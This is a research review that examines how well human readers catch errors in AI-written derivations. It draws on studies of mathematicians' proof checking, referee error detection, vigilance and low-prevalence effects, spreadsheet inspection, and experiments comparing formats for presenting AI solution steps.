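Weber asked the mathematicians to think aloud, which gives a rare record of how experts judge individual steps. Together they read 225 assertions that a reader could reasonably question. They accepted 122 immediately and without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on 6. They hesitated over the other 77 before finding some reason to accept them.

The reason amounted to a small proof in only 15 of those 77 cases. The mathematician gave an informal argument in 33 and relied on examples in 19, and the other 10 fitted no category. One mathematician had to judge whether 3 raised to any even power, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. They worked out that 3² + 1 = 10, said that this seemed fine, and moved on.

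The claim is true, but a single example can support a false claim just as well. Someone who tested the planted line about prime factors on 5, 13, 17 or 25 would have found nothing wrong, and would have needed 9 or 21 to refute it. Weber's participants said they knew from their understanding of number theory when they could rely on examples. One, a topologist, said examples were less useful in topology. A reader checking an AI derivation in an unfamiliar field would not have that understanding.

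Seven of the eight mathematicians also worked out what kind of proof they were reading, and whether its assumptions suited that kind of proof, before checking individual lines. This let them reject argument (d) at its second line, without working through the algebra that followed. Most of Selden and Selden's students tried to check line by line, and they rarely commented on an argument's overall structure.

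Outside the interview, the same mathematicians often don't check proofs at all. Three of the eight said they usually read a proof for its ideas and care less about whether it is valid. One said of journal papers, "I don't read the proofs", at least when already convinced of the result. The same person would probably believe a printed proof in an unfamiliar field, but another said they had to check every step when the field was unfamiliar. Weber's results therefore show how well experts can check a proof when asked. They may check much less carefully when they read AI output for their own purposes.

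Inglis and Alcock used an eye-tracker, a camera system that records where on the screen a person is looking, because people's accounts of their own reading can be wrong. They were particularly interested in warrants, the principles that allow one line to follow from another, which authors often leave out. In the planted argument, for example, the author supposes that there are finitely many primes of a certain form and then lists them. The unstated warrant is that anything finite can be listed. A reader has to notice that a step needs a warrant, work out what it is, and decide whether it is true.

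The two groups spent about the same total time reading, but students spent 55% of it on formulas and mathematicians 45%. Mathematicians moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 times for students, and nearly all the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the planted argument, mathematicians went back to the previous line and returned 14.9 more times for steps that needed a warrant than for steps that didn't, compared with 5.0 more times for students.

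This fits the idea that experts look harder for the connection between lines, but the evidence is limited. The warrant analysis covers one proof, in which six of the eight transitions needed a warrant, so people who looked back more often throughout the proof might show a bigger difference anyway. Eye movements also can't show whether a reader found the warrant or judged it correctly.

Eye-tracking found no evidence that mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely, although several of Weber's participants said they do. On average, mathematicians were halfway through their reading time when they first looked at the last line. One said after the session that she would normally scan a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. These proofs may have been too short to need skimming, and Inglis and Alcock later debated the point with Weber and a colleague. In studies of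 AI-written work, asking people how they checked a derivation would likewise be a poor substitute for observing them.

Inglis and Alcock suggest that authors could help readers by stating more of the warrants, the reasons why each step follows, so that readers only have to judge them. An AI system could do this easily. Inglis and Alcock also warn that readers may think less about a text that spells out everything.

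### When experts disagree about a missing step

The mathematicians agreed on every false step in the table but disagreed about argument (c), which leaves out a reason. All eight of Weber's participants saw how to fill the gap. If a prime number divides a product, it must divide one of the factors, so if 3 divides n × n, it divides n. They were split on whether a student at that stage was entitled to use this theorem without mentioning it. One rejected the argument, reasoning that the exercise would be silly if the class already knew the theorem.

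Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians split six to six on whether a calculus argument was valid. The argument aims to show that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) plus a constant. The usual formula for integrating a power of x fails when the power is −1, so the author applies it to nearby powers and lets them approach −1. The author assumes, without saying so, that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. One mathematician thought the argument was "probably valid" but worried about the calculus it took for granted.

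The disagreement could mean that some mathematicians had noticed a problem that others missed. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tested this by giving one undergraduate calculus argument to 109 research-active mathematicians. The mathematicians again disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most kept their verdict. If they had just overlooked the problem, more of them should have changed their minds. The researchers concluded that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

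Mathematicians seem to disagree mostly about arguments that are unusual or leave something out. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a proof by picture and a proof that relied on a computer, but they largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods. They also knew that colleagues might not share their view of the unusual proofs.

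Grading is another source of variation. In *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* (2016), professors marked the same seven student proofs, and their scores differed by at least three points on several of them, although they agreed that logical correctness was among the most important criteria.

There isn't always a correct answer to whether an omission in an AI-written derivation is an error, so readers can't always be scored on whether they flag it. If a researcher deletes a justification from a solution and counts everyone who accepts the solution as having missed an error, the count may include competent readers who filled in the gap themselves. The researcher can reduce this problem by stating in advance who the derivation is for and what its author may assume.

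### The effect of the author's name

Selden and Selden wrote that mathematicians seem to treat a proof as independent of its author, but six of Weber's eight participants said they would not check a mathematician's proof in the same way as a student's. Four said they were quicker to assume a doubtful statement was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to find out why it might be true if it came from a colleague.

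In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) took three proofs suitable for an introductory course and removed some details. Nine mathematicians read the shortened versions as a colleague's lecture material and generally approved of them. Some even thought the gaps were useful because they would make students think. When the researchers then presented the same texts as a student's work, the mathematicians became more critical. One explained that for a colleague's proof, "my default assumption is that [it] should be correct".

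The mathematicians all saw the colleague's version first, so some of the extra criticism may have come from reading the text a second time. The researchers also asked them directly whether the new author changed their view, which could have encouraged them to say yes. Mathematicians can also reasonably expect more detail from a student, whose proof is supposed to demonstrate understanding, than from a lecturer.

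In three experiments reported in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejía-Ramos showed students and research-active mathematicians the same arguments, either with the name of an expert mathematician or with no author. In some situations both groups found the argument more persuasive when it carried the expert's name. The researchers proposed that authority matters only when the reader is unsure about the argument. If so, an expert's name could make readers more likely to accept a step that they can't quite judge, but not one that they can see is false.

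None of these experiments involved AI, so what follows is inference. If people regard an AI system as a strong mathematician, they will probably give its questionable steps the benefit of the doubt and try to justify them. This is useful when the derivation is sound, but when it isn't, they may supply a plausible reason for a step that has no valid one, or assume that a reason exists and move on. The effect should be greatest for omissions and for steps near the limit of the reader's knowledge. People who distrust AI may instead treat its work like a weak student's, which would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

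Trusting a reputable source can be reasonable, because a doubtful step from a system that rarely makes errors is more likely to be right than the same step from a beginner. But that trust can be misplaced if the system earned its reputation on a different kind of problem. A human expert's reputation usually covers a fairly narrow field, while a chatbot's answers sound equally confident in any field.

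### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

Journals rely on referees to find mistakes in texts much longer than the proofs in these experiments. The best-known tests of how many they find come from medicine. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who returned a review commented on an average of two weaknesses. 10% commented on four or more, and 16% mentioned none. Hiding the authors' names or asking referees to sign their reports made no real difference to the number they found.

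If every referee had a one-in-four chance of reporting each weakness, independently of the others, about 10% would have reported none and 11% at least four. The actual results were fairly close to this, but more referees reported none, which suggests that some read less carefully than others.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 of the journal's referees. Each referee was sent three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. Some referees attended a training workshop after the first paper, some received a self-teaching package, and the rest had no training. On average, referees reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training had only a small effect.

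Referees who recommended rejection reported more errors. Over 60% of them noticed that the assignment of patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. The averages may understate what referees noticed, since a referee who finds one fatal problem has little reason to list eight more. But missing the fatal problem and letting the paper through is a failure of detection, however errors are counted.

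These were medical papers, and the errors were in areas such as study design, analysis and interpretation. A referee can suspect that a medical trial is biased without following a chain of inferences, and a flawed trial may still reach a true conclusion. These results therefore can't be used to estimate how often referees catch wrong steps in a derivation. They show that qualified people doing a familiar job can miss most of the errors in a long document, and that brief training may not help much. The next section covers studies of people inspecting spreadsheets and computer code, which is closer to checking a derivation line by line.

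Mathematicians rely on more than refereeing to judge whether a result is correct. According to Greiffenhagen (2023), who studied how mathematics journals check correctness, results gain acceptance if they "stand the test of time" and other mathematicians use them. A derivation that a chatbot writes for one person doesn't get this later scrutiny.

### Errors left in the mathematical literature

Some mistakes get past both the author's own checking and later readers. AI has recently made it much easier to look for them. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, describes a study for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. The team had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without refereeing, and search for explicit counterexamples.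 After a verification step, the team sorted the papers by how serious the model's findings were.

| | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Clear intent, but a literal gap in the statement | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In nearly two-thirds of the earlier papers, the model reported a counterexample to some theorem as stated. Most of these were technicalities or easy to repair, but 39 papers had a major error. The later set had only two such papers, which is compatible with a true rate of major errors anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

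Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because some authors had started checking their papers with AI before posting them. Over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged the use of AI by then, so the later set isn't a sample of purely human-written mathematics. Gehrunger also suggests that AI models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write. If so, the rate fell partly because the models missed more errors.

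A true theorem with an invalid proof would pass a search for counterexamples, so the share of papers with a faulty derivation could be higher than these figures. The figures also don't measure how well human readers find errors, because nobody knows how many people had read each paper closely. They are most useful as a rough base rate of errors in human work to compare with the error rates of AI-written mathematics.

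Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published journal papers over several months (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026). The AI flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. In some cases, a counterexample showed that a published theorem was false.

One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper in *Semigroup Forum*. The AI reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain functions incorrectly but that the theorem still seemed to hold, so a search for counterexamples would not have found the mistake. A co-author had noticed it a few months earlier, but the authors, and presumably the journal's referees, had missed it before publication.

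This was one person's informal check, and Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. But it shows that the reader's task is much easier once someone has located the error. Castillo-Ramirez estimates that confirming a specific objection, such as a lemma that fails when n = 2, takes a few minutes, whereas verifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

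## What sustained checking does to attention

Checking a long derivation can take hours, and a reader spends most of that time on correct steps. Psychologists have studied two effects that could make such a reader miss errors. People watching for a rare event tend to get worse at noticing it over time, and people searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears. Most of this research uses simple displays or medical images. Experiments with spreadsheets and computer code are closer to derivations, but they mostly measure how many errors people find, not how that number changes during a session.

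### How detection falls during a long watch

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of the job, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), participants watched a clock hand move in regular jumps for two hours and had to report the occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Later experiments suggest that at least half of the total decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, happens in the first 15 minutes.

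Urging Mackworth's participants to be especially attentive did not prevent the decline. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate it, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field.

One explanation for the drop in performance is that watching uses up limited mental resources. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue for this in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. People find vigilance tasks demanding and distressing, and ultrasound measurements show changes in the brain that accompany the drop. The rival explanation is that people have too little to do, so they get bored and their minds wander. Hemmerich and colleagues support this with experiments in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and better when the task was more engaging. A third account holds that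 people's resources stay constant but they increasingly feel they could be doing something better with their time. This resembles Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain.

These explanations call for different remedies. If checking exhausts readers, they need breaks. If it bores them, giving them something to do, such as writing down the reason for each step, may help more.

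Researchers also disagree about whether watchers become worse at telling signals from background (a fall in d′) or just less willing to report them (a higher threshold). False alarms often decline along with detections, and reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the drop in detections to a higher threshold. *The vigilance decrement* reports that a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a fall in d′ in the vast majority of them, but other researchers have since challenged that conclusion. A reader whose threshold has risen may still doubt a wrong step, so asking readers to report doubts as well as definite errors might catch some errors they would otherwise let through when tired.

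It is unclear how much of this applies to derivations. Unlike a double jump, which is over in a moment, a wrong step stays on the page, and the reader decides when to move on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay visible. Hemmerich and colleagues also report that people do better when they control the pace, and they cite a study of mammograms (breast X-rays) in which readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline with time. But *Vigilance and Target Detection* links true losses of d′ to tasks that are very difficult or place heavy demands on memory, and checking a derivation is often both very difficult and demanding on memory.

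Even if the decline Mackworth found applied in full, it would have only a modest effect. In the earlier model of a 100-step derivation, if the share of wrong steps caught fell from 70% to 63% halfway through, a reader who found no errors could be 71% confident that the derivation is correct, instead of 74%.

### Missing errors because they are rare

The rarity of errors may be a bigger problem than tiredness. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the trials, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage scans and skin lesions.

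Experts show the effect too. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, summarised in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. This study is more relevant to derivations than the clock test because a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out.

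People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reader used to catching arithmetic slips in a chatbot's work might overlook a misapplied theorem because they have hardly ever seen one there.

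As an AI system becomes more reliable, people are likely to catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose half of a system's derivations are flawed and readers miss 7% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 derivations, 500 are flawed and readers miss 35 of them. If a better system makes errors in only 1% of derivations and readers miss 30% of the flawed ones, 10 are flawed and readers miss 3. The user is much better off, but at a 7% miss rate readers would have missed fewer than one. These miss rates come from visual search, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

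The effect also makes it risky to apply a detection rate from an experiment to everyday use. Zhou and colleagues gave their participants nine flawed solutions out of ten, and those participants will probably find a larger share of the errors than users who come across one a month. In vigilance experiments, people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more of them than people who had practised with rare ones, whatever the frequency in the test itself. Months of using a reliable chatbot amount to practice with rare errors. Errors can also be rare within a derivation that is known to be flawed, because perhaps only one step in 100 is wrong.

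Mind wandering may explain much of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. But the researchers did not manipulate mind wandering, so something else could have caused both it and the misses.

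The effect is hard to get rid of. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms, so it may have made people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognising one. The equivalent for derivations would be to mix in some with planted errors and tell readers afterwards whether they found them.

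### Inspecting spreadsheets and code

A spreadsheet is like a derivation because each formula can depend on earlier results, and a wrong formula can look normal. In a 1999 experiment by Panko, people working alone found 63% of planted errors. They then met in groups of three, which found 83%. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) notes that the gains came from the errors individuals had the most trouble finding.

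The result for individuals is typical. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. But of 14 errors of varying complexity, half had detection rates below 40%, and three below 10%. Omissions are among the hardest to find. Panko's 1999 participants detected them much less often than other errors, according to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008).

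Evidence from spreadsheets suggests that planted errors are about as easy to find as natural ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), participants looked for mistakes that other people had made by accident, knowing only that their spreadsheet might contain some. They found 54 of the 97 mistakes, or 56%.

The group results also show that readers tend to miss the same errors. If three people each independently had a 63% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 95%, but Panko's groups found 83%. Similarly, in an experiment on computer code by Johnson and Tjahjono (1997), individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%, whereas three independent readers would have found 54%.

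Discussion doesn't seem to make up the difference. Panko's groups did better only by pooling the errors their members had already found separately. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) reports a separate experiment in which students worked alone. The researchers combined the results of every possible set of three students and calculated that such a group would have corrected 81% of the errors on average without meeting.

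The evidence on reading speed and session length is much weaker. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a review of research on human error, reports that lone software inspectors find 40% to 60% of errors, and fewer if the inspection is rushed or too long. Reading slowly and in short sessions is sensible, but the review's statement is a general summary rather than a measured curve, so readers can't use it to work out how many steps an hour is too many. To measure the effect of session length, researchers would have to randomly assign people to long and short sessions with similar material, because long inspections may otherwise involve harder code.

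Proofreading figures in the same review may help explain why wrong steps are hard to see. People catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that do, such as "love" for "live". Most wrong steps in an AI-written derivation probably resemble the second kind, because they are well-formed but false.

### Evidence from long AI-written derivations

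Fatigue might show up in the large collections of long AI solutions in which people have labelled errors. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such collection, DeltaBench. It contains 1,236 chains of thought from reasoning models of the time, covering mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The researchers thought it too difficult for people to review every step, so they had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each dealing with one subtask. The chains have 16 sections on average and up to 53. Annotators with postgraduate degrees then marked which sections contained errors.

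DeltaBench found that language models asked to find all the faulty sections did markedly worse on chains of reasoning of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens (word fragments) than on those of 1,000 to 3,000. Other models, which scored the sections one after another, performed worse overall, but their performance changed less as length increased. Language models don't get tired the way people do, so length can make errors harder to find even without fatigue.

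For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, marked every step of 200 AI-written solutions to problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and each of the three later rounds of review took about an hour. The longest solution took up to four hours. Solutions averaged about nine steps, so the first annotator spent an average of nearly ten minutes per step. In a typical vigilance experiment, performance would have stopped declining well before 90 minutes, but these annotators could take breaks, use software and consult an official solution.

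Neither dataset isolates fatigue, because the labels show where the models went wrong but not which errors readers missed. DeltaBench also uses chains selected because they were likely to contain errors, so its annotators did not have to look for errors that rarely appear. If such projects kept each annotator's first verdicts, comparing them with the final labels would show whether annotators missed more errors late in a solution or late in a working day.

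### Separating fatigue from other effects of length

If readers miss more errors in long derivations, fatigue is only one possible reason. They may have forgotten a definition or condition from an earlier page, so that they can no longer tell that a step violates it. They also have more places to look, and if they don't spend longer on the derivation as a whole, each step gets less attention. These causes should leave different traces:

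| Cause | When readers should miss more errors | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | After long work, even in a short derivation | A break |
| Forgetting | When a step depends on something far back, even if the reader is fresh | Showing the earlier statement beside the step |
| More places to look | When there is less time for each step | More time, or narrowing the search to one passage |

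An experiment could separate the effects of derivation length, error position and time already spent checking by varying all three. For example, readers could check derivations of 10 or 100 steps, with one planted error near the beginning, middle or end. Half the readers would start fresh and half would start after 90 minutes of similar work. Varying the starting point is needed because people usually read from top to bottom, so they reach late errors when they are most tired. For a fair comparison, the same error should appear in each position, which is possible if the derivation contains independent lemmas that can go in any order. Some derivations should have no error, so that researchers can tell whether tired readers become less able to recognise errors or just less willing to report them.

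The experiment would need many participants if errors were as rare as they are in good AI systems. Suppose 400 people each check 20 derivations, one of which is flawed. That gives 400 chances to catch an error, or about 33 for each of the 12 combinations of length, position and prior work. With so few, a true detection rate of 60% could easily be measured as 50% or 70%. Including more flawed derivations would make the measurements more precise, but it would also make readers more alert to errors than they are in ordinary use.

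## Experiments with planted errors in AI-written steps

In two controlled experiments, ordinary readers tried to find a known mistake in short AI-written solutions, and the results differ on how best to present the steps. Zhou and colleagues found that readers did better when an interface gave the steps more structure. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that readers did best with a plain chain of thought. Smaller studies of students and programmers add evidence about mistakes that AI systems made themselves.

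### Ten school problems, nine of them wrong

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and dropped four who averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds per question. Each of the remaining 125 checked ten solutions to word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school questions for testing language models. Participants said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. They worked in a classroom with no time limit and took about a minute per solution.

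The solutions had four to seven steps. The team took the mistakes from an existing dataset, and every participant saw one of each of the nine types plus one sound solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model, laid out the same content in four formats, and each participant saw only one of them:

- **Plain text** gave the steps as ordinary paragraphs.
- **Stepwise text** showed one step at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
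- **Pseudo-code** turned each step into a line of a simple program that the reader could run line by line.
- **The graph** drew each quantity as a box, with lines showing how one led to the next.

The last three formats also placed the problem beside the solution, listed its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Flawed solutions flagged (possible range) | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
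|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 71–82% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 78–90% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 81–92% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 84–95% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Always answering "incorrect" would have scored 90%, but the averages still limit how many flawed solutions each group can have flagged. In the table, the low end of each range assumes that everyone accepted the sound solution, and the high end assumes that nobody did. Only the graph's range lies entirely above the range for plain text.

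A greater willingness to call solutions wrong is unlikely to fully explain why readers of the graph led readers of plain text by 19 percentage points in locating the error. Readers of plain text left at most 29% of the flawed solutions unflagged. If they had flagged all of those too and guessed the step, they would have gained about seven points at most.

It is less clear how often readers of plain text found the wrong step, because Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether their figure of 66.1% is a share of all flawed solutions or only of those that a reader flagged. If it covers only the flagged ones, readers located the error in about half of all flawed solutions. Both rates are low for undergraduates checking arithmetic meant for children.

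The paper also reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for its overall tests of accuracy, localisation and response time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors. The response time result is the hardest to believe, because the follow-up comparisons found no significant difference in time between any two formats.

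The evidence for the interactive formats therefore comes from the separate comparisons with plain text. After a correction for multiple tests, the graph's advantage is clear for both accuracy (p = 0.003) and localisation (p < 0.001). The advantage of stepwise text is only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.047 for accuracy and p = 0.045 for localisation). The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy. Since they shared several features that plain text lacked, the experiment can't show whether the colours, the summary or the layout made the difference.

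In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues compare the formats for each of the nine types of error. They find no significant difference for any type, though the interactive formats scored higher on most. They conclude that the benefits of interactivity extend across error types, but they have too little data to show this. Each participant saw each type once, so there are about 31 answers per format for each type. If the true detection rates for some type were 73% and 85%, samples of that size would usually not show a significant difference.

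These tests also don't show whether omissions are harder to catch than false steps, because they compare formats within each error type, not the types with each other. The next section describes a study of moral reasoning that examines error types more directly.

### One problem in six formats

Lim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to solve problems under six kinds of instruction. These included GSM8K problems, questions that require combining facts from several texts, and puzzles in logic and arithmetic. They kept 27 problems that the model had answered correctly under all six instructions, and the solutions averaged 3.8 steps. They then planted a wrong calculation or a wrong premise in 42 solutions to nine of these problems.

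Fifty people completed the study, all recruited through courses that the principal investigator taught. Each person received one problem for judging structure, one for finding errors and one for rating trust. They saw all six formats for each problem in random order. In the error task, some solutions contained a planted error and others were correct.

| Format | Errors detected | False alarms | Wrong step identified | Willingness to rely on it (1–5) | Votes for most helpful |
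|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with no instruction to reason | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3.32 | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 4.04 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 3.37 | 0 |
| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 3.88 | 13 |
| A series of sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 3.52 | 11 |
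| A general template, then its application | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 3.54 | 7 |

Lim and colleagues emphasise that the plain chain had the fewest false alarms, on 7.7% of sound solutions, and the best error localisation, at 95.5%. They contrast this with the plan format, which had false alarms on 19.2% of sound solutions, although more participants chose it as the most helpful overall than any other format. The sub-question format had the most false alarms, at 20.8%.

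The groups are too small to support much of a conclusion about false alarms. Two of 26 readers raised a false alarm with the plain chain, compared with five of 24 with sub-questions. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm when the solution was sound, so some of those readers may only have been undecided.

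The localisation results are stronger. A gap as large as the one between the plain chain (21 of 22) and the plan format (12 of 21) would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Readers did about as badly with the template format as with the plan format. But they did nearly as well with sub-questions (19 of 21) as with the plain chain, so added structure itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Plans and templates may make errors harder to locate because they describe the solution before carrying it out. A reader may then blame the description when the experimenters had planted the error in the execution, or the other way round.

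The localisation rate also covers only cases in which a reader picked a specific step in a flawed solution. As a share of all flawed solutions, it falls to 88% for the plain chain, 73% for sub-questions, 50% for the plan format and 44% for the template.

Readers who found the faulty step often classified the error differently from the researchers. In the plan format, none of the 12 readers who found the step chose the error type that the researchers had recorded. In the plain chain, 10 of 21 did. Readers also often disagreed about which step in a sound solution mattered most.

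Seeing the same problem repeatedly probably made the task easier than ordinary checking. Participants judged three of the attempts in the majority-vote format separately, so each participant saw eight solutions to the same problem. Those who had already read a correct solution could compare the others with it, which may be why readers detected at least 92% of the errors in every format. Random ordering spreads this advantage evenly across formats but doesn't remove it.

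The mix of problems also differed between formats. For the questions about facts in several texts, the team planted errors only in the sub-question and template formats, so the plain chain's 95.5% comes entirely from the other two kinds of problem.

### Preference and trust

The participants' preferences conflict with their performance less than Lim and colleagues suggest. The plan format beat the plain chain by only 13 votes to 11 as the most helpful overall, and the plain chain got the most votes, 16, for making incorrect steps easiest to detect. The clearest mismatch is the sub-question format, which had the highest false-alarm rate even though 16 people said it best helped them evaluate a solution critically, compared with six for the plain chain.

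Participants also gave the plain chain the highest ratings for reliance (4.04 out of 5) and ease of understanding (4.12). They rated the template the hardest to understand (3.08). On a scale where 1 meant "I would definitely verify it" and 5 meant "I would not verify it", the averages ranged from 1.84 for the direct answer to 2.64 for the plan format. That average and the plain chain's 2.44 both fall between "probably verify" and "not sure", although Lim and colleagues describe high trust with low willingness to verify as a risk of the preferred formats.

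These ratings can't show whether trust was well calibrated, meaning that it would fall when a solution was wrong. The team planted errors only in the problems for the detection task, and participants rated their trust on other problems, whose solutions were all sound. High reliance on the plain chain was therefore appropriate in this study, and it is unknown whether it would have dropped if the chain had contained a mistake.

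### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments tested different kinds of structure. Zhou's team kept the steps the same and changed only how it displayed them. Lim's team gave the model different instructions, which changed the text itself. A graph of an existing solution adds no claims for the reader to check, but a plan or a template does. Readers may benefit from seeing the same steps more clearly but still lose track of an error when the solution contains more material.

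The two designs were also sensitive to different effects. Participants in Zhou's experiment saw only one sound solution each, so an increase in false alarms would have been hard to detect. In Lim's error task, about 43% of the judgments concerned flawed solutions, so false alarms were easier to observe. But participants in that task already found so many of the errors that a better format could hardly have improved detection.

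Zhou's participants each saw and rated only one format, while Lim's saw all six and chose between them, so the two sets of preferences are not directly comparable. In Zhou's study, the graph received the highest ratings for understanding and for finding errors, and it also produced the best results.

The results are compatible if structure helps readers by displaying the same steps more clearly. To test this, researchers could take a plain chain and a planned solution to each problem, with about half of the solutions free of errors, show each as both text and a graph, and give every reader a new problem each time. For now, the evidence favours showing a short calculation as a graph, but gives little reason to ask a model for a plan or a template to make its errors easier to find.

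### Errors that models made themselves

Planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes on its own. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested 38 engineering students on four genuine answers from GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. The multiple-choice questions covered basic mechanics and electromagnetism, and each answer came with a brief rationale. The model had made both mistakes consistently when the researchers repeated the questions.

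Students accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). The paper states in one passage that students were worse at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones, but the counts and the later discussion contradict this. Pooled across students, d′ is about 2.2, compared with about 0.2 for the undergraduates who judged short proofs in Inglis and Alcock's experiment. But a student could judge the model's choice by answering the physics question unaided and comparing the results, so the high d′ doesn't show how well students checked the reasoning.

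Students who used AI more often were less accurate (correlation −0.36, p = 0.025). Those who were more confident they could spot AI errors also tended to do worse, but that result was not statistically significant. Each score was out of four and the average was 3.4, so these correlations depend on one or two answers per student. Frequent AI use may make people less careful, or weaker students may use AI more.

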